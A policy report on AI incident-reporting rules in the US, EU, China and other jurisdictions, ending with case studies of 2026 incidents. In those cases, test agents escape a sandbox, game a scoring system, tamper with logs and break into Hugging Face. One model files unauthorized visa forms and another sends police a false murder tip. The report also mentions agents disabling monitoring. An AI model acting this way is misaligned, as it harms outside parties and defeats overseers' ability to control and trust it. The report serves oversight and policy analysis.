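The best arrangement is probably to let the receiving office pause a model very briefly, perhaps for 72 hours, when it has good reason to fear serious harm. The Secretary would have to approve anything longer, and a judge would have to approve anything beyond about two weeks. Officials could then act immediately but couldn't stop a model for six weeks on their own authority. The same office could issue corrective orders, with a quick appeal to someone who hadn't worked on the case.

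A separate board should investigate the causes of the worst incidents. Congress should give it the power to issue subpoenas and test models, but not to punish. The board should work independently of the regulator, except that if its investigators find that a model is still dangerous, they should have to warn the regulator that day rather than wait for the final report.

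## The European Union, China and other countries

The European Union has already given one institution much of the authority that Congress is still debating. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives incident reports from the developers of the most capable models. The Commission can then question a developer, test its model and demand that it withdraw the model from the market. China sets much shorter reporting deadlines, but mainly for cyber incidents and illegal content. Most other countries require no reports from the companies that train models.

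### Reports to the AI Office

The EU's AI Act has two reporting channels, one for powerful models and one for products that use AI in risky ways. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if it took more than 10^25 calculations to train. That is a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and the FRONTIER bill, so the European duty also covers smaller models. The developer must report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay" and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

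Article 55 doesn't set a reporting deadline in days. The details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can choose to sign. A signatory must file its first report within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports should eventually cover the chain of events, the root cause and any related patterns, such as earlier near misses. American drafters could usefully copy these deadlines for explaining an incident in full.

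The code also sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights and cases in which a model copies out its own weights. The Act's definition of a serious incident mentions neither. A signatory should therefore report a theft that has hurt nobody, but a company that never signed could argue that the law doesn't require it to. Meta refused to sign in 2025. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* notes that the code can help a developer demonstrate compliance but can't fulfil its legal duty. A 2026 amendment removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that haven't signed it.

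The AI Office learns of near misses more slowly, if at all. Under the code, the developer decides whether a near miss has seriously undermined its argument that the model's risks are acceptable. If it has, the developer updates its safety framework or its report on the model, and the AI Office learns of the event from the update. The weakness is that the company that notices the problem also decides whether anyone else should hear about it.

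The Act may have a bigger gap for unreleased models, because it mainly covers models that a company places on the EU market. If a developer kept its strongest model for its own research and an agent running on it escaped, the developer might not have to report the escape to the AI Office.

The Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2, 2026. It can also demand documents, evaluate a model or hire experts to do so, and request that the developer fix, restrict or withdraw the model. It can fine a developer that refuses such a request. The *Mapping* study identified evaluation bodies in eleven jurisdictions, and only the AI Office could act on its own findings. The office has contracted METR to help it assess the risk of losing control of a model.

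Little is known about how well this works. No Article 55 report, or fine for failing to file one, appears to have become public. This is only weak evidence of failure, because the power to fine is four months old and the reports are generally confidential. But Anton Leicht, a critic the study discusses, argues that enforcing the Act against frontier developers is politically fragile. A large fine against an American developer would be good evidence that he is wrong.

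### Reports to national authorities

The Act's other channel, in Article 73, covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The reports go to national market surveillance authorities, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance* (2025) explains. These are the bodies that police the safety of products on sale. The process works like this:

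1. A business that uses the system and identifies a serious incident informs the company that provides it, and then the national authority.
2. The provider reports to the authority in the country where the incident happened, investigates and takes corrective action.
3. If the incident may have violated fundamental rights, the authority tells the national bodies that protect those rights.
4. The authority has seven days from the provider's report to take appropriate measures, which can include a recall.
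5. The authority notifies the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

This design has two features that the American bills mostly lack. The user of the system must also report, so officials don't depend entirely on the provider's account. The recipient has a deadline too, so reports are less likely to go unread.

Sector law often takes precedence over the AI Act. If an AI medical device injures a patient, the manufacturer reports the injury under medical device law and reports only violations of fundamental rights under the AI Act. A similar rule applies to some other providers that already have equivalent reporting duties. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) leaves only a few articles of the Act in effect for AI in products such as cars and aircraft, and these don't include Article 73, which covers incident reporting.

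The Omnibus also requires the Commission to specify, by August 2027, where it can limit the Act's duties because product law already protects people equally well. Article 73 isn't among the duties it may limit, so companies could be spared some design and testing paperwork but would still have to report incidents.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus, which took effect on July 27, 2026, changed who receives some reports. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026), the AI Office now has sole responsibility for an AI system if the same provider developed both the system and the general-purpose model behind it. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* gives August 2 as the start date for this change. Under the new Article 75(1a), these providers report serious incidents directly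 to the AI Office. The deadlines and fines stay the same.

| What goes wrong | Who reports | Where the report goes first |
|---|---|---|
| A frontier model contributes to a long power failure | The model's developer | AI Office |
| A hiring tool discriminates, and its provider also made the model | The provider | AI Office |
| A hiring tool discriminates, and its provider licensed the model from another company | The tool's provider | National market surveillance authority |
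| An AI medical device injures a patient | The manufacturer | The authority for medical devices |

The new arrangement should help officials notice when a fault in a product comes from the underlying model. But reports about two hiring tools built on the same faulty model could still go to different authorities, and the AI Office would see the connection only after the national authority passed its report on. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, notes that the arrangement also has listed exceptions, which national authorities supervise instead of the AI Office.

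The Omnibus also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The European Union explains in the regulation's opening paragraphs that technical standards were late and that member states were slow to set up their own arrangements for governing AI and assessing products. Incident reports are supposed to go to a national office, so a reporting duty is of little use if that office isn't ready.

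The *Mapping* study counts Article 73 as already in force, but it probably applies to almost nothing yet, because a company can't be required to report on a high-risk system until the rules defining such systems take effect. The hiring-tool examples in the table therefore mostly describe future obligations. For now, Article 55 is the main reporting channel.

The delay gives the European Commission time to finish its guidance on Article 73. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the Commission invited comments until November 7, 2025, on definitions, examples and a standard form.

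### China's rules on content and cyber incidents

In China, reports go mainly to the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, which also oversees online censorship. Convergence Analysis (2024) reviewed China's rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. All three sets of rules require companies to report illegal material to the authorities. Under Article 14 of the generative AI rules, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model through further training and report the content.

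Article 14 also covers illegal activity by users. If a Chinese provider discovers a customer using its chatbot to write scam messages, it must act against the customer, keep records and inform the authorities. But Chinese law prohibits much political speech, so a report under Article 14 may have nothing to do with safety. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, so Article 14 wouldn't require a report if an agent escaped inside a developer's laboratory.

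China's rules on cybersecurity incidents come closer to what American legislators have in mind. The December 2023 draft that Convergence Analysis describes sorted incidents into four grades and gave companies one hour to report anything in the top three. The final measures, in force since November 1, 2025, keep the four grades but vary the deadline according to who is reporting:

- Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. They report to the regulator for their sector and to the police.
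- Central government bodies have two hours.
- Other network operators have four hours. They report to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration.

Officials must then quickly pass the most serious reports up to the national level. The operator must submit a full analysis within 30 days of dealing with the incident. An operator that doesn't know the cause can report the basic facts first and add the rest later, so the short deadlines are less demanding than they look.

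The draft's thresholds are low by American standards. An incident reached the reportable grades if it caused direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $694,000) or interrupted the water, power or transport of more than 100,000 people. American laws set the threshold for a catastrophe at $1 billion, more than a thousand times the draft's financial threshold.

These measures indirectly cover some failures of AI models. They apply to harm to networks and data, including harm from software defects, so a power company would have to report a serious outage that an AI agent caused. The duty falls on the operator of the damaged network, as it does under CIRCIA, the American cyber reporting law, so the agent's developer would not have to report damage to someone else's network. If a model deceived its developer or turned out to have dangerous biological knowledge, nobody would have to report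 it as a cybersecurity incident unless it also damaged a network or data.

China's reporting is fast but probably less candid, because the Cyberspace Administration can punish the companies that report to it and, in serious cases, suspend a generative AI service. The rules are still changing. According to the World Internet Conference, China added measures on humanlike chatbots in April 2026 and a policy document on AI agents in May.

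### Twenty jurisdictions and 27 provisions

The *Mapping* study is the most detailed survey of how other governments handle AI incidents. It covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, counting the EU as one. Five researchers searched official legal texts and policy documents between June 8 and July 30, 2026, and asked outside experts to check the findings for each jurisdiction. When a completed search found no rule on a subject, they recorded that as a result, so readers can tell where rules are missing and where no one searched for them.

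The researchers checked each reporting rule for four elements: a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions that require or recommend reporting. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence. Two are the EU's Articles 73 and 75(1a). The third is a Brazilian resolution that gives courts 72 hours to report harmful events involving their own use of generative AI, with corrective orders as the consequence.

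| Finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Reporting provisions | 27 |
| Provisions with a deadline in hours or days | 6 |
| Provisions with no stated consequence | 19 |
| Provisions with both a deadline and a consequence | 3 |
| Jurisdictions with no reporting duty of their own | 10 of 20 |

The ten include Canada, Switzerland, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates, as well as France and Germany, which rely on EU law. Outside the EU, the researchers found no binding rule in force that requires AI model providers to report serious incidents.

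The study left out defense and national security rules, and it counted only duties that begin after serious harm, so it would exclude a rule that covered only near misses. It also examined only what the rules require and could not show whether anyone files reports.

Omitting penalties is sensible when a reporting system is meant for learning. India, for example, plans a national AI incident database that deliberately attaches no penalties to reports, and an Indian committee has recommended a tolerant approach to reporting in finance. The four-part test is better suited to judging whether a government can hold a company accountable.

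Eight of the 27 provisions use a reporting channel from another field. In India, guidance from the cybersecurity agency includes AI-assisted attacks among the events that companies must report within six hours. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells financial firms to file a report if the use of deepfakes or generative AI makes them suspicious. This approach is quick because companies already know where to report. But the existing rules may not require a report of an AI failure, even a dangerous one, if it involves no data breach, outage or suspicious payment.

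### South Korea and Japan

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, is binding but doesn't create a channel for reporting serious incidents. With a supporting decree, it imposes safety duties on AI companies and sets a computing threshold. The only incident reporting provision the *Mapping* study found is in separate guidelines for the financial sector, which ask companies to inform their supervisor immediately if an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur.

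The Korean guidelines are unusually broad because the words "may occur" allow a bank to report an incident before it causes harm. But the guidelines are voluntary and have no fixed deadline or penalty. They also would not cover a Korean developer whose agent escaped from a test. This may change, since the government was consulting in the summer on a further rule for operators of high-performance models.

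Japan has no binding law on general-purpose AI that met the study's criteria, but its 2026 guideline on how the government buys and uses generative AI includes AI-specific reporting channels, with one provision for public bodies and another for their suppliers. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey", and a supplier that ignores it risks losing government business.

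Like the proposed reporting program for American defense contractors, Japan's guideline covers only systems that the government buys. If the same model failed at a private hospital, the guideline would not require the supplier to report the failure. Japan's channel may still give officials more information about general-purpose models in the near future than South Korea's law does, because the companies that sell those models have a reason to use the channel.

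### Do reports cross borders?

Within the EU, information about serious incidents should reach the Commission as well as national authorities once Article 73 of the AI Act has systems to apply to, because national authorities must notify the Commission of every such incident. There appears to be no similar duty to share reports among the EU, the United States and China. If an American developer's agent disrupted a private hospital in Osaka, California's emergency office could share any report it received with other American authorities, but it would have no duty to tell Japan, and the hospital might not learn whose agent it was.

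In its November 2026 comparison of 24 countries, the World Internet Conference found that only about a quarter met its standard for domestic incident reporting. The standard required an official channel, a legal duty to report and a public record of having handled a specific AI incident since 2024. Fewer than 30% had stable arrangements for sharing risk information and holding exercises with other countries.

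Even that second figure is generous, because a country could qualify by joining a multinational exercise with an AI scenario and issuing a safety notice with a foreign agency, without ever sending anyone an incident report. The comparison also relies on public documents, so it could miss confidential exchanges between security agencies. It doesn't include overall scores for individual countries.

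The OECD has made more progress on a common form. Its reporting framework, published in February 2025, has 29 criteria that governments can adapt to their own laws, such as the harm, the people affected and the AI system involved. The European Commission says it seeks to align its Article 73 guidance and template with the OECD's work. If American agencies did the same, officials could compare American and European reports without first checking whether "serious harm" had the same definition in both.

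But the framework doesn't require anyone to submit a report. As Sidhu and colleagues note, it also uses the OECD's harm-based definition of an incident, so governments that followed it closely would have no common way to describe an agent that escaped without causing damage. Other countries might most want to hear early about this kind of event.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It recorded about 2,700 in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025 and more than 4,600 in the first eight months of 2026, according to the World Internet Conference. These records come from news stories, so more press coverage can raise the count even if AI systems fail no more often. The monitor can't include incidents that companies keep secret.

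Several groups want to go further. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarizes a December 2025 meeting of 36 experts from 12 countries, recommends that international bodies develop or encourage shared collections of incident reports. The World Internet Conference suggests specialist contact points in each country, common criteria for escalating an incident and agreed response deadlines. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create a World AI Cooperation Organization. A statement from the conference held there at the same time called for international crisis-management mechanisms, but this falls far short of a duty to report.

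Sharing full reports would be difficult, because the United States and China each have reason to fear that the other would exploit any unfixed security flaws the reports described. A short warning would be much easier to agree on. In September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, governments adopted a treaty that requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The United States, China and the Soviet Union all joined, even though they were unwilling to share their nuclear secrets.

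An AI version could begin with a contact point in each country, staffed day and night, and a duty to call when an escaped agent may have entered another country's systems. The first call would only need to identify the affected network and explain how to recognize and block the agent. The calling government could withhold the developer's name and the details of the model.

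## How the rules apply to three incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into another company's systems, filed visa applications with the State Department and sent police a false tip about a murder. Apparently nobody was injured, which makes the incidents a good test of the reporting rules, because the rules differ most in how they treat events without casualties.

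### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its experimental models could hack. The agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI dates the incident to July 7–13. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board that week, although each was supposed to be working in its own sandbox. They spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, according to a complaint California later filed, summarized in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

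OpenAI announced the break-in on July 21, eight days after that period ended. Hugging Face published a technical account later that month. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote it, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026).

OpenAI said the incident did not affect customer data, but Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets. Both statements could be true if OpenAI meant only its own customers. An official who read only OpenAI's account might not have learned that the datasets were accessed, which is a good reason to collect a report from the victim as well.

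On August 26, OpenAI published a technical report and METR published an outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). For the review, two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. This access was unusually good, but OpenAI granted it voluntarily and chose which dates counted as part of the incident. A government investigator should be able to examine the weeks before and after those dates.

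### Twenty visa applications

A State Department official told Curi and colleagues that an Anthropic test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through the public form on the department's website. Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the applications were incomplete and that the agents filed them after practice versions of the site failed to load. The department processed none of them, and the official said the model had not hacked or compromised any of the department's systems.

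Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September. It told the State Department on October 8 and the White House task force on October 9, then published a report late that evening. The report described a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them, but did not name the department. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Anthropic left out names because some of the affected parties asked it to.

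The task force called the incidents "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems, which sounds much worse than the State Department's description. Both descriptions are defensible, since a false application can be fraud even without a break-in. A rule limited to security breaches would probably not cover these applications, but a rule that covers any breach of the operator's limits would.

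### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote, "I may have information regarding this case," and claimed to have seen someone matching the description near a street named on the page. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of the killer. The model left the name and contact fields blank.

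Anthropic had told the model to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and carry them out. It had forbidden the model to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden submitting forms.

Anthropic found the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police found it in their records only after Anthropic told them. The website had marked it as spam, so it had never reached homicide investigators. The department called the delay "unacceptable", and police officials met with Anthropic representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

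The public first heard about the tip from the police. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) carried the department's statement on the afternoon of October 9, before Anthropic had published its report. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic said it had briefed the White House on the cases involving federal, state or local agencies and had notified each agency.

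### Was a report due in California?

California's SB 53 almost certainly didn't require reporting the visa applications or the false tip. A loss of control is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the deception provision covers lies to the developer, not to the police.

The break-in is harder to classify. Cal OES judged that it fell below the threshold, which is clearly right for the triggers that require an injury. But the agents also tried to deceive the scoring system and tamper with logs. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, so the exemption for tests designed to provoke deception may not apply. In that case, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in if the scoring system or the logs counted as part of its controls or monitoring, and if the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Hundreds of agents coordinating an attack that nobody asked for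 seems like decent evidence of that risk, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were only pursuing a better score.

No report to Cal OES about any of the three incidents is publicly known, but the office keeps reports confidential, so a company could have filed one voluntarily. New York's law will use California's definition, so it would probably apply the same way if the incidents happened again next year.

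### What the other rules would have required

FRONTIER's July text would almost certainly have required OpenAI to report the break-in to the new Under Secretary of Commerce, because it makes a loss of control reportable even if nobody is hurt. Because the agents spent two and a half days attacking another company, OpenAI would have only a weak argument against reporting. Its best one would be that it could have stopped the agents at any time, which would matter if "loss of control" meant only an inability to stop a model.

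The visa applications are harder to classify because the model used a public form. On a broad reading, Anthropic lost control when the model submitted forms it was supposed to leave unsent. A narrow reading would not count this as a loss of control, because Anthropic could have stopped the model at any moment and merely failed to notice what the model was doing.

The gap in Anthropic's instructions matters for the tip, because if the model was allowed to submit forms, it arguably stayed within its limits, and the company's real mistake was to set them badly. The same argument could keep the tip outside the October guidance's definition of a control incident. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models, and if Haiku 4.5 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, FRONTIER wouldn't cover it, however badly it behaved.

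Representative Moran's bill clearly covers the break-in, since the agents bypassed safeguards and gained unauthorized access. It might cover the visa applications if an instruction to stop before submission counts as a safeguard. It probably doesn't cover the tip, because the model deceived the police rather than its operators. The bill's category for near misses wouldn't cover the tip either, even though a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control stopped it, because that category applies only when one of the bill's other listed events nearly happened.

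The EU's AI Act requires reporting only when an incident causes serious harm, and none of the three clearly did. But OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. The break-in might qualify, though OpenAI could argue that the Act mainly covers models on the European market and that the models involved were experimental. The Commission could not yet fine developers in July.

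The table shows how each rule would apply if it had been in force and had covered both companies. "Depends" marks answers that depend on interpretation. The deadlines are the latest possible, counted from July 21 for the break-in, September 30 for the visa applications and September 28 for the tip. OpenAI may well have known enough to start the count before its announcement.

| Rule and recipient | Hugging Face break-in | Visa applications | False police tip |
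|---|---|---|---|
| California, to Cal OES | Depends on the deception trigger, though Cal OES said no; August 5 if due | No | No |
| FRONTIER, July text, to the Under Secretary of Commerce | Almost certainly; July 24 | Depends on "loss of control"; October 3 if due | Depends on "loss of control" and the model's size; October 1 if due |
| Moran's bill, to the Secretary of Commerce | Yes; July 28 | Depends on what counts as a safeguard; October 7 if due | Probably not; October 5 if due |
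| EU law and code, to the AI Office | Depends on the code's cybersecurity category and whether the Act covers the models; July 26 if due | No | No |

If the federal bills had covered the visa applications, Anthropic would have missed both deadlines. It contacted the task force on October 9, at least six days after FRONTIER's deadline and two days after Moran's.

### California's suit against OpenAI

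On November 16, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. He accuses them of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law and creating a public nuisance, which means interfering with rights that a community shares. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). An AI safety group had already sued OpenAI over the hack, ABC News reports.

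Xinhua's account of the suit mentions no claim that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53, as expected after Cal OES said the hack fell below the threshold. But the state alleges in its complaint that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases of agents escaping its control in tests, of which the company had made only 27 public.

OpenAI may have had no legal duty to publish the others, and many of them may have been minor. The gap still suggests that the public record doesn't reliably show how often agents escape. It also gives a rough idea of how many reports a broad definition would produce. If all 80 had to be reported as losses of control, an agency could easily handle them, since NHTSA expects more than 9,000 crash reports a year. The broadest category in Moran's bill would presumably produce far more reports.

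The state is seeking $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If a court counted each incident as one violation, 80 incidents would cost the two defendants $400,000 in total, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be much larger if the court instead counted misleading statements or the customers who saw them. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations.

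The request for court orders probably matters more than the money. A judge could require OpenAI to change how it tests models, which neither Cal OES nor any federal agency clearly has the authority to do today. But OpenAI's testing methods may be completely different by the time the case ends.

The suit could also make companies less candid. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as OpenAI's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer might reasonably conclude that publishing such findings is legally risky. Moran's use restrictions wouldn't prevent this, because they protect reports to the government, not a company's blog posts or research papers.

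OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. That is a fair point about the industry, but it doesn't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The state has to be able to punish deception. It could do so while discouraging candor less if it relied on what OpenAI concealed or misrepresented, instead of treating a frank research paper as an admission.

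### Most of the delay came before discovery

A faster reporting deadline would have done little to get word of the false tip to the Philadelphia police sooner. They heard about it after 81 days, and Anthropic itself didn't know for the first 72 days. FRONTIER's 72-hour deadline would have shortened the remaining nine days to three, and the report would have gone to the Commerce Department, not the police.

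Late detection did more damage in the visa case. Anthropic missed the first application in May, and its model submitted 19 more in August. If somebody had noticed the first one within a week or two, Anthropic could probably have prevented the rest.

Anthropic had been looking for problems over the summer. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, 2026, describes how the company reviewed old test records and found that Claude models had broken into three organizations' systems. The review covered cybersecurity tests, so it probably would not have included an agent filling in forms on ordinary websites. The false tip was 12 days old when the paper was published, and it went unnoticed for another two months.

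Congress can't fix this just by asking questions. In August, Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic how often its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorized containers in the past year. In a September 2 letter, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the company's reply insufficient, partly because it didn't address that question or include the logs. But even if Anthropic had answered openly, it would have left out the visa applications, because it hadn't found them yet.

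Better monitoring would help more than a shorter deadline. OpenAI concluded in its technical report that its product guardrails would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. That suggests the company already had a tool that could have raised the alarm but wasn't using it where agents were practicing attacks. Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

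A regulator could turn that precaution into a rule. Developers would have to monitor any test agent with live internet access and review the alerts within a day or so. A test that relies on a practice website should also stop if the site fails to load. These requirements would slow some research, and monitors will still miss things, especially if agents learn to disable them. But the requirements address the 72 days when nobody knew about the tip, which no reporting deadline can do.

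### Small incidents with a shared cause

The visa applications and the false tip did almost no damage, and it would be strange for a federal agency to treat either as an emergency, but together they are informative. Anthropic attributed most of the behavior in its October report to what it calls "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The agents at Hugging Face seem to have done something similar on a far larger scale, since they went well past the test's limits while trying to succeed at it.

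An official who saw reports from both companies might have asked other developers to check for the same tendency. But the official would probably have received no reports under California's rules, and might have received only OpenAI's under FRONTIER.

Companies can set their own rules in the meantime. Anthropic says it is establishing clear criteria for what to report about its models' behavior and when. This is welcome, but the criteria won't bind other developers.

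A simpler rule would require developers to report any case in which an agent they are testing or training does something to an outsider's system without the outsider's consent. It would cover all three incidents, however "loss of control" is defined and whether or not the agent technically followed its instructions. It should exclude ordinary browsing, which would otherwise flood the agency with reports. Developers could report events as mild as the false tip in a monthly list, but would have to report a break-in within 72 hours.

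### Telling the people affected

Organizations often don't notice when an agent has used their systems. The Philadelphia police didn't notice, and neither did two of the three organizations that Claude broke into, according to *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026). Until the developer tells them, they can't check for damage or remove false information from their records.

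SB 53, FRONTIER's July text and Moran's bill require developers to report to the government. An agency might then tell the victim, but it could also assume that the developer had already done so. The October guidance advises companies to inform affected parties, and the White House task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved", but neither is legally binding.

A law could require the developer to notify the affected organization directly, within 72 hours of identifying that organization. The notice should describe what the agent did, when, and which records or accounts it accessed. Hugging Face could then identify and warn the customers who owned the five datasets, which OpenAI might not have been able to do. If police needed a short delay to protect an investigation, the receiving agency could approve one.

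One argument against such a duty is that a developer may not know in the first days whose system its agent entered, and a mistaken warning wastes the recipient's time. This problem mostly goes away if the time limit for notice starts when the developer identifies the victim. Companies may also fear that a notice will invite a lawsuit, but that is a weaker reason for silence, because an organization that an agent has harmed should be able to find out who was responsible.

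A victim can be notified without publicity. A private company may have good reasons to keep its name out of the news, at least until it has fixed whatever let the agent in. Government bodies have less claim to that privacy because they answer to the public.
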